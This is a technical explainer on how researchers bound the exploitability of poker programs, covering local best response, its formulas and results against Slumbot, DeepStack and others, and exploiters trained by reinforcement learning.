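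The most relevant figure for limit hold'em comes from MIVAT, a 2009 technique. *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) notes that MIVAT reduced the standard deviation in the heads-up limit game by up to about 62%. If the same reduction were possible in a match against Cepheus, the lifetime threshold would drop to 0.40 mbb/g, and the one-sided test would detect Cepheus's flaw in about 99% of lifetimes. Bowling was one of MIVAT's two inventors, so the people who set the standard knew the technique well.

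This undermines the claim that a lifetime of play cannot distinguish Cepheus from an exact solution, at least if the observer may use any statistical method. It does not affect the claim about winning, because AIVAT improves the estimate of the opponent's edge without changing how much the opponent wins or loses. A perfect opponent would still finish 6% of lifetimes with less money than at the start.

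The best defense of leaving luck uncorrected is that there is no natural place to stop once the observer may correct for it. Burch and colleagues show that with a perfect value function and full knowledge of both strategies, the corrected result of every hand can equal the expected winnings exactly, with no variance. The observer could then detect any flaw from a single hand. In practice, an exact best response calculation already reveals the flaw, and is how we know that it is 0.986 mbb/g. A perfect opponent would know this too, since nobody can play the best response without first working it out. The lifetime standard is therefore best understood as a measure of how much the flaw matters to someone at the table, who wins or loses actual chips, rather than of what an analyst could find out.

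Counting chips also leaves the evaluator nothing to adjust. Kim and Sandholm fitted the value function to the same 10,000 hands they were evaluating, which Pluribus, a program for six-player no-limit hold'em, had played with professionals. With one such function, all 14 players appeared to win more than 2,000 mbb/g, which is impossible because one player's winnings are another's losses. With other functions, they could make the same player a statistically significant winner or loser. They conclude that the evaluator must fix the value function before seeing the data. A definition of "solved" that allowed such corrections would have to specify the value function, and would become stricter whenever someone found a better one.

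### Cepheus against human visitors

After publishing the article, the group let visitors to its website play Cepheus in matches of 100 hands. In 2017 it reported that in the first two years, visitors using 39,564 usernames had played 3,564,094 hands, and Cepheus had won by 169.9 ± 5.2 mbb/g, more than three times the margin that professionals consider sizable.

That average is weak evidence about strong players. Only 7,878 of the usernames had completed at least one match. Players could also continue while ahead and quit while behind, and with so many of them, the highest scores probably belonged to the luckiest.

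To try to separate skill from luck, the group kept the 821 usernames that had played at least 500 hands and divided each one's hands into two sets. It used one set to rank the players and split them into five equal tiers, then measured each tier's results on the other set, so that lucky hands in the ranking set would not inflate those results. From the weakest tier to the strongest, Cepheus won 225, 195, 119, 106 and 87 mbb/g. Even the top tier lost by well over the professionals' margin of 50 mbb/g.

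This procedure does not remove every selection problem. The 821 usernames are about 2% of the total, although they account for half the hands. If visitors who started badly tended to give up, those who reached 500 hands had better luck than average, and some of that luck is in both sets. Cepheus's true margin against these players would then be larger than reported. The visitors were also anonymous and played for free, so the top tier may include few professionals, and some players may have been less careful than they would have been with their own money.

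Visitors' games against Cepheus could not have tested the claim that it essentially solves the game. The visitors were not playing the best response, and the margin of error over more than three million hands was 5.2 mbb/g, five times Cepheus's exploitability. That margin almost exactly matches the assumed standard deviation of 5 big blinds per hand, so either the assumption held in play against people or the group used it to calculate the margin.

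## How local best response works

No-limit hold'em has too many betting sequences to compute an exact best response. Lisý and Bowling's local best response (LBR) instead plays ordinary hands against the program under test and works out each action only when its turn comes. Like the exact calculation for limit hold'em, LBR tracks the opponent's full range, but it replaces everything after the next action with a simple guess.

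### Tracking the range

At the start of a hand, LBR gives the same probability to each of the 1,225 hands the opponent could hold. Whenever the opponent acts, LBR looks up how often the program would take that action with each hand and applies Bayes' rule:

new probability of a hand = old probability × chance that the program takes this action with that hand, rescaled so that all the hands add up to one.

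Suppose two hands are equally likely, and the program would bet 90% of the time with the first and 30% of the time with the second. If the program bets, LBR assigns the first hand three times the probability of the second. LBR also rules out any hand that contains a public card.

The resulting range is exact because LBR computes it from the program's own probabilities and never groups similar hands. Lisý and Bowling regard this as the method's main advantage, since most of the programs they tested use card abstraction.

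### Scoring the actions

LBR next computes w, its chance of winning if nobody bets again. For each hand the opponent may hold, it deals every possible combination of the remaining public cards and counts how often its own hand wins. It then averages the results over the opponent's range. After the flop, there are 990 ways to deal the last two cards against each opposing hand. Before the flop, there are about 1.7 million ways to deal all five.

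Folding scores zero, because the chips already in the pot are gone whatever LBR does next. Let P be the size of the pot, including any bet that LBR faces, and let c be the number of chips it needs to call. Then

value of calling = w × P − (1 − w) × c.

If there is nothing to call, c is zero and the formula gives the value of checking.

A bet may also make the opponent fold. To score a bet of b chips (on top of any call), LBR looks up how often the program would fold each hand to that bet, and averages over the range to get f, the overall chance of a fold. Hands that often fold become less likely if the opponent stays in, so LBR adjusts the range and calculates a new chance of winning, w′. Then

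value of betting = f × P + (1 − f) × [w′ × (P + b) − (1 − w′) × (c + b)].

The first term is the pot that LBR wins when the opponent folds. The bracket covers the case where the opponent stays in. LBR then either wins the pot plus the opponent's matching b chips or loses the c + b chips it has just put in. LBR scores every bet on its list this way and takes the action with the highest score. If no score is above zero, it folds.

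Suppose the pot is 10, there is nothing to call, and LBR has a 0.4 chance of winning. The only bet it considers is 10. The opponent would fold to it half the time, and LBR would have a 0.3 chance of winning against the hands that don't fold.

- Checking: 0.4 × 10 = 4.
- Betting: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (0.3 × 20 − 0.7 × 10) = 5 − 0.5 = 4.5.

LBR bets because its gains when the opponent folds outweigh its average loss of 1 when the opponent calls. It can therefore bluff without being programmed to.

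Both scores are estimates. The score for checking ignores any later betting by either player, and the score for betting treats a raise by the opponent as a call. If the opponent does raise, LBR updates the range and scores its options again. The score for an all-in bet is exact on any round, because the opponent can only fold or call and no more betting is possible. However, LBR may be comparing it with a badly wrong score for checking.

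### Why the winnings are a lower bound

Bad guesses do not invalidate the measurement, because the evaluator reports the chips LBR wins, not its scores. LBR uses only its own cards, the public cards, the betting and the program's strategy, so it is a legal strategy and cannot win more on average than a best response. A bad guess can only make LBR play worse, which lowers the bound. Lisý and Bowling note that the same would hold if LBR looked further ahead or used a different rule to value the rest of the hand.

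The argument would fail if LBR had information that a legal opponent could not have. This could happen with programs that translate bets randomly. Such a program might treat a bet of three-quarters of the pot sometimes as half the pot and sometimes as the whole pot, so a single query does not reveal its overall probabilities. Lisý and Bowling therefore have LBR query the program several times and average the answers. They then draw a fresh sample to decide the program's actual action, because reusing an earlier one would give LBR a clue to how the program had translated the bet in this hand.

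The bound also holds only on average. Over a finite number of hands, LBR may by luck win more than a best response would on average. It is safer to quote the lower end of the confidence interval, though for a 95% interval even that is too high about one time in 40. An evaluator who tries four versions of LBR and quotes the best result has up to four chances of making this error.

The same argument applies to games other than poker. *PokaiTrainer* (2026) describes a program for competitive Pokémon battles and tests it against an exploiter. At each decision, the exploiter sees the program's strategy and chooses the best reply according to a fixed local evaluation. Where that evaluation does not apply, such as when choosing a team, the exploiter copies the program. A win rate of 50% means the exploiter has found no weakness. Each test used 256 games, so sampling error alone is about six percentage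 points either way.

### Access, cost and sampling error

LBR needs the program's action probabilities for every hand the program might hold, but only in situations that arise during play or that LBR's own bets would create. It can therefore test a program such as DeepStack, which computes its strategy as it plays and has no complete strategy to examine. Because LBR needs these probabilities, it cannot test a human player or a program that reveals only its chosen actions.

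The queries account for much of LBR's running time. If LBR considers n bets and has to query the opponent's strategy separately for each of the 1,326 possible hands, playing a hand can take up to 1,326n + 1 times as long as in an ordinary match. Lisý and Bowling's longest list had 56 bets: all-in and 55 sizes from 5% of the pot to about 95 times the pot. With that list, play can be up to about 74,000 times slower. Programs that solve the later rounds during play usually compute the strategy for all hands at once, which reduces the factor to n + 1, or 57.

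Lisý and Bowling ran 10 to 20 copies of LBR at a time on machines with 24 processor cores. A batch of 1,000 hands took under half an hour when LBR could only fold or call, and up to eight hours with the full list of bets. At eight hours per batch, one machine would need roughly two to three days for 100,000 hands. LBR is still in use, and it takes little processor time with a shorter list of bets. *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* (2026), which trains a no-limit program, reports about 12 processor-hours for each LBR test, compared with about 120 for playing the same version against the older program Slumbot.

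Sampling error can be large because LBR often plays for big pots. For example, against a player who always calls, the best response's winnings have a standard deviation of about 132 big blinds per hand with stacks of 200 big blinds, compared with about 5 in limit hold'em. Without a correction for luck, 100,000 hands would give a 95% confidence interval of about ±820 mbb/g. That interval is small compared with an average win of 50,000 mbb/g, but it would hide a flaw worth a few hundred mbb/g.

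Lisý and Bowling reduce the error by dealing each hand twice, with the players in opposite seats, and by averaging the result over all the hands the opponent might have held. Together these make the confidence intervals about 20% narrower, equivalent to playing about 56% more hands. In *OpenHoldem*, which presents a set of tools for testing no-limit programs, Li, Xu and colleagues (2020) point out that AIVAT can also be applied to LBR's matches.

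Slow programs still limit how many hands can be played. Moravčík and colleagues used 10,000 hands to compare three versions of DeepStack that considered different bet sizes, but each result had a margin of error of almost 220 mbb/g, so they could not tell which version was the hardest to exploit.

### Opponents with known answers

The player who always calls is a useful test of LBR because the best response to it is known. With stacks of 200 big blinds, a best response waits for the last public card and gains about 50 big blinds per hand. Lisý and Bowling tried LBR against this player and two others that ignore their cards. The table shows LBR's winnings in big blinds per hand. When LBR starts in round 3, it checks or calls throughout the first two rounds.

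| LBR's options | Always calls | Calls half the time, otherwise raises at random | Chooses any legal action at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, from round 1 | 0 | 7.1 | 15.7 |
| Fold or call, from round 3 | 0 | 16.2 | 2.2 |
| Also pot-sized bet or all-in, from round 1 | 34.0 | 23.1 | 39.1 |
| Also pot-sized bet or all-in, from round 3 | 49.0 | 24.4 | 80.7 |

Against a player who always calls, LBR finds about two-thirds of the true exploitability of 50 when it can bet from the first round, and almost all of it when it has to wait until the third round to bet. Lisý and Bowling say it finds the full amount if it waits until the fourth.

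This follows from the formulas. The opponent never folds, so f is zero and w′ equals w. Subtracting the value of calling from the value of betting leaves (2w − 1) × b. If w is above one half, this difference grows with the size of the bet, so LBR goes all-in immediately.

Suppose each player has put one big blind into the pot and has 199 left. LBR has a 0.55 chance of winning, and the remaining public cards will either raise this to 0.85 or lower it to 0.25, with equal probability. LBR scores checking at 0.55 × 2 = 1.1 big blinds and going all-in at 0.55 × 201 − 0.45 × 199 = 21, so it goes all-in. If it checked first, it could then go all-in at 0.85, which is worth 141, or check again at 0.25, which is worth 0.5, for an average of about 71. LBR's score for going all-in is correct, but its score for checking leaves out the option to bet later with better information.

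Acting greedily hurts LBR much less when the rules limit the size of a bet. Timbers and colleagues report that LBR finds 99.1% of the always-call player's exploitability. They describe the game as no-limit in the text but as limit in the table's caption, and their exact value matches the limit figure that Johanson and colleagues had calculated. In limit hold'em, a bet on the flop does not use up the chips needed for later bets, so LBR loses little by betting as soon as it is the favorite. The always-call player also suits LBR unusually well because it never bets or folds, just as LBR's guess assumes.

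In the same table, LBR finds only 64.6% of the exploitability of a player who acts at random, even though that player is very weak. Timbers and colleagues explain that beating this player requires planning several actions ahead. The player may call one bet and fold to the next, but LBR's scores leave out the second bet. One step is enough against a player who always folds, and LBR finds 99.7% of that player's exploitability.

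### Why more options can lower the result

Giving an evaluator more strategies to choose from cannot lower restricted exploitability if the evaluator finds the best one. But LBR plays one particular strategy for each list of allowed bets, without searching for the best, so a longer list may produce a worse one. For example, the LBR that bets from the first round has every option of the LBR that waits until the third, yet it wins 15 fewer big blinds per hand against the always-call player.

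Betting too early can also drive out an opponent who would have put in more money later. In the earlier decision with a pot of 10, suppose each player has exactly 10 chips left, so the bet is all-in and its value of 4.5 is exact. Suppose also that if LBR checks, the opponent will bet its last 10 chips on the final round whatever it holds, and that the last card will make it clear who has won. LBR can then call in the 40% of cases where it has the better hand, winning 20 each time, and fold in the rest. Checking is therefore worth 8, not the 4 that LBR estimates, so LBR bets and wins 4.5 when it would have won 8 if it were not allowed to bet.

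Moravčík and colleagues give the same explanation for why LBR sometimes does better without early bets. Calling in the early rounds keeps the opponent in and builds the pot, so the program's later mistakes cost it more. For this reason, *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* also has LBR check and call through the first two rounds. But when LBR could only fold or call, waiting reduced its winnings against the random player from 15.7 to 2.2 big blinds per hand. An evaluator therefore usually has to try several settings, and the highest true average among them is the best lower bound.

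A more direct remedy is to search several actions ahead against the fixed opponent, as Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021) do in *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*. Beyond that point, they estimate the value of the game as if both players would play an equilibrium. In Leduc hold'em, LBR did about as well as the one-step version of their method, and deeper versions outperformed it. Looking further ahead did not always increase the winnings, because the estimate at the end of the search still assumes equilibrium play from an opponent who does not play an equilibrium.

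## What local best response found in no-limit poker programs

Lisý and Bowling built LBR to test entrants in the Annual Computer Poker Competition, where researchers had until then judged no-limit programs only by their match results. In 2016, the margins between the top three programs were all below 24 mbb/g, about half of what professionals call sizable. The winner, Carnegie Mellon University's Baby Tartanian8, beat Eric Jackson's Slumbot by 12 mbb/g, and third-placed Act1 lost to the other two by an average of 17 mbb/g. LBR, however, won thousands of mbb/g from both Slumbot and Act1.

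### Losses four times the cost of folding

Lisý and Bowling asked all three teams for their programs, but only the Slumbot and Act1 teams could help before the deadline. They added Hyperborean 2013 and Hyperborean 2014, earlier entries from the University of Alberta. All four programs use card abstraction and betting abstraction, which means they plan with only a few bet sizes and translate any other bet into one of those.

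In each setting, LBR played 50,000 deals twice, once from each seat. The table shows its winnings in mbb/g with 95% confidence intervals. When LBR starts in round 3, it checks or calls in earlier rounds.

| LBR's options | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot 2016 | Act1 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fold or call, from round 1 | 1,048 ± 68 | 721 ± 56 | 522 ± 50 | 407 ± 47 |
| Also pot-sized bet or all-in, from round 3 | 4,040 ± 147 | 3,852 ± 141 | 4,020 ± 115 | 2,597 ± 140 |
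| The program's own bet sizes, from round 3 | 4,743 ± 163 | 4,789 ± 156 | not tested | not tested |
| 56 bets, from round 1 | 619 ± 117 | 574 ± 125 | 763 ± 84 | 2,429 ± 134 |
| 56 bets, from round 3 | 5,062 ± 152 | 4,675 ± 152 | 3,763 ± 104 | 3,302 ± 122 |

Lisý and Bowling conclude with 97.5% confidence that each program is exploitable for more than 3,180 mbb/g. That number is the lower end of Act1's interval in the last row, and the other three programs lost more. Folding every hand loses 750 mbb/g, less than a quarter of that. Even an LBR that could only call or fold won between 407 and 1,048 mbb/g.

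Human professionals have won far less than this. In 2015 a team of four beat Claudico, another program built on abstraction, by 91 mbb/g over 80,000 hands. If Claudico was as exploitable as the programs in the table, the professionals won at most 3% of what a best response would have. They had to infer Claudico's strategy from its play, whereas LBR uses the exact probabilities of a program's actions.

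LBR also ranks the programs differently from the competition. Slumbot beat Act1 in their match, though Moravčík and colleagues regard the two as statistically indistinguishable. Yet LBR's best result is higher against Slumbot (4,020 mbb/g) than against Act1 (3,302). This doesn't quite prove that Act1 is less exploitable, because both figures are lower bounds and a better exploiter might win more from Act1. With 56 bets from the first round, LBR does better against Act1 than against Slumbot. Its greedy early bets hurt its results against the other three programs, but it is unclear why Act1 was an exception.

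Lisý and Bowling did not test Baby Tartanian8, but they expected it to be highly exploitable because it used purification, which replaces a random choice between actions with the single most likely one. Purification let the program fit the competition's disk limit. *PokaiTrainer* measures a similar effect in Pokémon battles, where payoffs run from −1 to 1. In positions that the program has solved, a best response gains an average of 0.0004 against its full mix of moves, but 0.117 if the program always plays the most likely move.

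### Separating the cards from the bets

Either kind of abstraction could have caused the competition programs' losses. To separate their effects, Lisý and Bowling limited LBR to the bet sizes in each Hyperborean's own abstraction, so that the program never had to translate a bet. LBR still won almost as much. Against Hyperborean 2013, it won 4,743 mbb/g with the program's own bet sizes, 94% of the 5,062 it won with all 56. Against Hyperborean 2014, the extra bet sizes did not increase its winnings.

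Lisý and Bowling did not know exactly which bet sizes Slumbot and Act1 were built to handle, but such programs almost always include a pot-sized bet and all-in. Using those two bets, LBR won 4,020 mbb/g against Slumbot and 2,597 mbb/g against Act1. Lisý and Bowling therefore attribute most of the exploitability to card abstraction.

Grouping hands is more dangerous in no-limit than in limit because the bets can be larger. If a program groups the best possible hand on the final round with a hand that loses to a few others, it must respond to an all-in bet the same way with both. A bad call can then lose most of a stack of 200 big blinds, compared with one fixed bet in limit hold'em. LBR can look up how often the program calls with each hand, so it can bet heavily when its own hand beats most of the hands the program would call with.

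The figures separate the effects of cards and bets only roughly. LBR does not search for its best overall plan, so its result with 56 bets may understate what an opponent could win with unusual bet sizes. The losses to familiar bets may come partly from how the programs were trained, as well as from the coarseness of the groups. The programs had trained against opponents who grouped hands as they did, and in limit hold'em CFR-BR had more than halved one Hyperborean strategy's exploitability without changing the groups.

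### A program that distinguishes every hand

Full Cards provides the opposite test, because it distinguishes every hand but its strategy was computed with only four actions. Even with stacks of 100 big blinds instead of 200, the strategy filled almost two terabytes and took about 14 processor-years to compute. It loses at most 90 mbb/g against an opponent limited to the same four actions, while the Hyperboreans lost more than 4,700 mbb/g to bets that were included when their strategies were computed. The difference is more than fifty-fold, and the shallower stacks and shorter list of bets probably explain only some of it.

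Full Cards does badly once it has to translate bet sizes. LBR won 2,403 mbb/g against it with its full list of 56 bets, and still won 1,849 mbb/g with only the minimum bet, all-in, and bets of two, four and eight times the pot.

A bluff on the final round shows how translation loses money. A bluff the size of the pot breaks even if the opponent folds half the time, so folding about half the time is a reasonable defence against that bet. Suppose a program treats a bet of half the pot as pot-sized and still folds half the time. The bluffer now risks half as much to win the same pot, for an average profit of

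0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 pots,

even with a hand that never wins when called. Large bets cause the opposite error. If the program treats a bet of twice the pot as pot-sized, it calls too often, and an opponent with a strong hand collects the larger bet.

The version of Full Cards that lost 2,403 mbb/g used "hard" translation, which always maps a given bet to the same known size. With "soft" translation, which chooses at random between the nearest sizes, LBR's winnings fell to 1,981 ± 224 mbb/g, still more than twice what a player would lose by folding every hand. Some of that drop may be due to LBR playing worse, because it had to estimate the program's probabilities from ten random samples at a time.

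Schmid blames translation for LBR's success against abstraction-based programs, and calls soft translation "a Band-Aid on a bullet wound". His explanation fits Full Cards, but the Hyperboreans lost most of their chips without translating any bets. Lisý and Bowling's explanation fits both cases. A program with limited memory can distinguish more hands only by planning for fewer bets, and LBR can exploit either limitation. They thought that closely approximating equilibrium in no-limit would need a substantially different approach.

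### DeepStack and re-solving

DeepStack works out each decision when it arises, starting from the actual cards and pot, so a bet of an unusual size is part of the situation it solves.

Hidden cards make it harder to solve the rest of a poker hand on its own than to search ahead from a chess position. A program seems to need the opponent's range, which depends on a strategy it cannot see. DeepStack avoids this problem by tracking its own range and, for each hand the opponent might hold, an upper limit on what the opponent should be able to win with that hand from this point.

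When DeepStack has to act, it looks for a strategy for the rest of the hand that keeps the opponent within all of these limits. It picks an action at random according to that strategy, updates both lists, and discards the strategy. It updates the lists again when new public cards are dealt. Neither list needs to change when the opponent bets, so DeepStack never has to match the bet to a familiar one.

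Solving the rest of the hand would take too long, so DeepStack usually looks ahead only to the end of the current betting round. Neural networks estimate what each hand is worth after that. DeepStack also considers only folding, calling, betting one of two or three amounts, and going all-in. This leaves a game of about ten million decision points, which one graphics card solves in under five seconds.

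LBR lost to DeepStack in all four settings that Moravčík and colleagues tried:

- by 428 ± 87 mbb/g when it could only fold or call;
- by 383 ± 219 with pot-sized and all-in bets in the last two rounds;
- by 775 ± 255 with 56 bets in the last two rounds;
- by 602 ± 214 with 56 bets on the flop only, where DeepStack relies most on its networks.

The first two results provide little evidence about DeepStack's exploitability, because Full Cards did about as well in the same settings. Full Cards beat LBR by 424 mbb/g in the first and by 536 in the second, although a best response with the same four actions would have beaten it by 90. DeepStack could have a similar weakness despite its win of 383.

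The settings with 56 bets are more informative. Full Cards lost 2,403 mbb/g in one and 1,008 in the other, while DeepStack won in both. This is good evidence that DeepStack avoids the errors that translation causes. It does not show how much a cleverer opponent could win, and Moravčík and colleagues say their experiments do not prove that DeepStack is flawless.

They did prove a bound on exploitability for an idealized version of the method:

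exploitability < k₁ε + k₂/√T,

where ε limits the error in the estimated values, T is the number of CFR iterations at each decision, and k₁ and k₂ are constants that depend on the game. The proof does not cover the program that played, because considering only a few bet sizes breaks one of its assumptions. Zarick, Pellegrino and colleagues (2020), in *Unlocking the Potential of Deep Counterfactual Value Networks*, identify the remaining risk. DeepStack's limits on the opponent's winnings come from a calculation in which the opponent had only a few bets to choose from. If some other bet is worth more to the opponent, those limits are too low. Zarick and colleagues believe that this hardly matters in practice as long as the program considers a few good bets.

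DeepStack takes another shortcut when it acts first in a betting round. It gives 90% weight to the assumption that the opponent holds the range DeepStack's previous solution predicted. This saves time, but it gives up the guarantee if the opponent has played differently. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) reports that every earlier search program for these games used such "unsafe" search at least in part. An opponent could exploit it by playing the early rounds to reach later ones with unexpected hands. LBR looks only one action ahead, so it could find such a plan only by chance.

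### Later programs faced easier tests

Several groups have since reported LBR results for programs of their own, usually as evidence of low exploitability. The programs differ widely in design:

- Zarick and colleagues rebuilt DeepStack from its published description, then improved it to make Supremus.
- Brown and colleagues trained ReBeL by self-play and had it search during play as well.
- *Student of Games* (Schmid and colleagues, 2021) describes one method that learns chess, Go, poker and the board game Scotland Yard.
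- Gruslys, Lanctot and colleagues (2020), in *The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic*, trained a neural network called ARMAC that plays without search and uses the same four actions as Full Cards.

The table shows how much each program won against LBR, in mbb/g, so a negative number means LBR found a weakness. The margins are 95% intervals for Full Cards, DeepStack and ARMAC, and one standard error for the rest. Gruslys and colleagues give their results in chips, which are converted here at 100 chips to the big blind, as in *Student of Games*.

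| Program | LBR may only fold or call | LBR may bet the pot or all-in, last two rounds | LBR has 56 bets, last two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Cards | 424 ± 37 | 536 ± 87 | −2,403 ± 87 |
| DeepStack | 428 ± 87 | 383 ± 219 | 775 ± 255 |
| DeepStack, rebuilt | 536 ± 68 | – | – |
| Supremus | 951 ± 96 | – | – |
| ReBeL | – | 881 ± 94 | – |
| Student of Games | 434 ± 9 | – | – |
| ARMAC | −460 ± 260 | 8,670 ± 870 | – |

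The last column is blank for every program after DeepStack, although that setting showed how exploitable Full Cards was. Student of Games faced an LBR that could not bet at all, and its result is almost identical to Full Cards' result. ReBeL faced only pot-sized and all-in bets. It is designed to add unusual bets to the game it solves, which should protect it from translation errors, but it was not tested for this.

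The size of a win over LBR is also a poor way to rank programs, because any win leaves the same lower bound of zero on exploitability. Zarick and colleagues describe Supremus as less exploitable than DeepStack against LBR because it won more. Supremus may well be less exploitable, but its larger win doesn't show that.

Gruslys and colleagues would have found no weakness in ARMAC if they had tested it only against versions of LBR that could bet. ARMAC won about ten times as much as ReBeL did from an LBR that could bet in the last two rounds, but it lost to one that could only fold or call. After one hour of training it was already beating the betting version by 4,270 mbb/g, and after 18 days it was still losing to the fold-or-call version.

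Resisting LBR also does not guarantee good results against other programs. The rebuilt DeepStack lost to a later version of Slumbot by 63 ± 40 mbb/g over 150,000 hands. The 40 is a standard error, so that could still be a tie. But the 2016 version of Slumbot had lost 522 mbb/g to the same fold-or-call LBR that the rebuilt DeepStack beat by 536. *PokaiTrainer* reports the reverse for one version of its program, which was competitive with a fixed set of opponents while LBR exploited it in every mode of play.

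### Libratus and the strongest programs today

Libratus, created by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat four top professionals by 147 mbb/g over 120,000 hands in January 2017. No LBR result for it appears to have been published. The comparison table in the ReBeL paper, which Brown co-wrote, has an LBR column, but the entry for Libratus is blank.

Libratus used a precomputed abstract strategy early in a hand and re-solved its strategy only later, so the early rounds are the natural place to look for a weakness. LBR is badly suited to finding one there because it usually does best when it waits until the last two rounds to bet, when Libratus was already re-solving. A win for Libratus against LBR would therefore have provided little evidence about its early play.

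Brown and colleagues also measured ReBeL's exploitability directly in a reduced game. Both players had to check or call through the first two rounds, and the measurement used one fixed set of four public cards and at most nine actions per decision. ReBeL was about as exploitable as a strategy computed by running 125 iterations of CFR on the whole reduced game. Brown and colleagues note that top poker programs typically use between 100 and 1,000 iterations. This test could detect weaknesses that an opponent must plan ahead to exploit, which LBR would miss, but it covered only a tiny part of no-limit hold'em.

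Independent researchers cannot easily fill the gap, because LBR needs a program's action probabilities, and Brown and colleagues withheld ReBeL's poker code over the risk of cheating. No exact figure or useful upper bound seems to exist for the exploitability of any program that plays full no-limit hold'em. In September 2026, *Regularized policy gradient with learned mixtures of Gaussians for games* still tested a new no-limit strategy with an LBR that bets only the pot or all-in, and only in the last two rounds. Full Cards had beaten that version of LBR by 536 mbb/g ten years earlier.

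## Exploiters trained by reinforcement learning

Local best response (LBR) looks only one action ahead and scores its options with a rule made for poker, so it misses plans that take several steps and cannot test programs for other kinds of games. Reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error from rewards, can avoid both problems. It suits the task because the strategy under test stays fixed. A fixed opponent always acts with the same probabilities in a given situation, so the exploiter can treat it as another source of chance, like the deck. The two-player game then becomes a single-player decision problem, and its optimal solution is a best response.

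Timbers and colleagues turned this idea into a general method called ISMCTS-BR (information set Monte Carlo tree search best response), published in its final form in 2022. It adapts the training method of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself.

### How the exploiter learns

In any situation, a neural network gives the exploiter an estimate v of how much it will win from there, and a probability p(a) for each action a, which serves as a first suggestion. Before acting, the exploiter improves on these suggestions by simulating the rest of the game many times. Each simulation has four steps:

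1. The exploiter works out the opponent's exact range with Bayes' rule, as LBR does, and draws one private hand from it.
2. It plays the game forward from the current situation, drawing the opponent's actions from the opponent's real strategy and any new cards from the deck.
3. When it reaches a situation that it has not simulated before, it stops and takes the network's estimate v as the result. If the game ends first, it uses the actual result.
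4. It adds the result to the running average for every action it chose along the way.

The exploiter chooses its own actions in step 2 by a rule taken from AlphaZero. In its standard form, the rule picks the action with the highest value of

Q(a) + k × p(a) × √N / (1 + n(a)),

where Q(a) is the average result of action a so far, n(a) is how often the exploiter has tried it, N is the number of tries for all actions together, and k is a constant. The second term favors actions that the network suggests and the exploiter has rarely tried. It shrinks as n(a) grows, so the average results gradually take over.

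Step 1 matters because the opponent's betting reveals something about its cards. Suppose the opponent is equally likely to hold a hand that beats the exploiter's or one that loses to it. The opponent bets 90% of the time with the strong hand and 30% with the weak one. After it bets, the pot is 20 and calling costs 10. A search that deals both hands equally often would value a call at 0.5 × 20 − 0.5 × 10 = 5. But after the bet, the strong hand is three times as likely as the weak one, so a call is worth 0.25 × 20 − 0.75 × 10 = −2.5. Earlier versions of this search drew hands from the wrong range, and they do not converge to a best response however long they run.

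The exploiter keeps its averages by information set. Results against all the hands the opponent might hold go into the same average, so the exploiter has to choose one action for all of them and cannot base that choice on the hidden hand that was drawn.

After each game, the network trains on what happened. It adjusts its outputs to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log p(a),

plus a small penalty on large network weights. Here z is what the exploiter actually won, and π(a) is the share of simulations that chose action a. The first term pulls the estimate v towards the real results. The second pulls the suggestions p towards the choices the exploiter made after searching. The next search then starts from better suggestions and can find plans that the previous one missed.

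### Access and computing power

ISMCTS-BR queries the program's strategy in every simulation, so it ideally needs the program's action probabilities. Timbers and colleagues suggest training a second network to imitate the program if those probabilities are slow to compute. If an evaluator can see only the program's chosen actions, they can query it repeatedly and estimate the probabilities. The lower bound on exploitability remains valid with either method, provided the exploiter's final score comes from games against the real program. However, a poor imitation weakens the exploiter, and Timbers and colleagues warn in an earlier version of the paper that this could make the program look more robust than it is.

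The method also has to store a probability for every hidden state the opponent might be in. This is easy in hold'em but impossible in games with too many hidden states to list.

Each experiment used about 128 of Google's TPU chips to play games and four more to train the network. Training ran for 100,000 steps of 2,048 examples each, or about 200 million examples, whereas LBR needs no training.

### Tests against known answers

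Timbers and colleagues first tried the exploiter on simple players whose exploitability they knew or could bound. The table shows how much of a best response's winnings the exploiter recovered. In no-limit, the exploiter could only fold, call, bet the pot or go all-in.

| Opponent | Leduc hold'em | Limit hold'em | No-limit hold'em |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Always calls | 99% | 97% | 99% |
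| Always raises | 99% | 89% | at least 77% |
| Calls or raises with equal probability | 100% | 94% | at least 95% |
| Acts at random | 98% | 90% | – |

The "at least" figures assume that a best response wins 50 big blinds per hand. Timbers and colleagues consider this an upper limit for these players, so the true shares may be higher.

They also ran LBR against three of the players in limit hold'em. They report the sum of the losses in the two positions, so the figures here are half of theirs, in mbb/g.

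| Opponent | ISMCTS-BR | LBR | Exact best response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 750 | 750 | 750 |
| Always calls | 1,135 | 1,155 | 1,165 |
| Acts at random | 3,980 | 2,845 | 4,400 |

LBR does slightly better against the player who always calls, whose play matches LBR's assumptions, but the trained exploiter, ISMCTS-BR, wins 40% more than LBR from the random player. Its advantage is larger in no-limit against the player who calls or raises with equal probability, where it wins 47.9 big blinds per hand, compared with 24.4 for the best LBR result.

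All of these players ignore their cards, which makes them easy to learn. A harder test used strategies that CFR+ had produced after only ten iterations. These strategies react to the situation but still have flaws. In small versions of the bidding game Goofspiel and the board game Scotland Yard, the exploiter won between 94.9% and 99.9% of what a best response would win. The percentages become unreliable as the opponent approaches equilibrium, because even a best response then wins very little, and a small absolute error changes the percentage a lot.

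An evaluator cannot skip training and use a near-perfect strategy as the exploiter. The earlier version describes matches between a CFR+ strategy trained for 1,000 iterations and a weaker program trained by reinforcement learning. The CFR+ strategy won 87% of the available reward in Liar's Dice, a bluffing game with hidden dice, but only 30% in Leduc hold'em.

### A weaker result against Slumbot

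The most realistic poker test was against Slumbot 2016. Its author, Eric Jackson, supplied the original data files, and Timbers and colleagues ran them with newer code and the settings he thought matched best. ISMCTS-BR won 1,259 mbb/g using the same four actions as before. Timbers and colleagues note that this is more than any LBR that could bet from the first round had won, the highest being 763 mbb/g.

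However, LBR had won 4,020 mbb/g from the original Slumbot by checking or calling until the third round and then betting only the pot or all-in. The trained exploiter could take all of those actions. If the reproduction plays like the original, a best response limited to the exploiter's four actions would win at least about 4,000 mbb/g, more than three times what the trained exploiter won.

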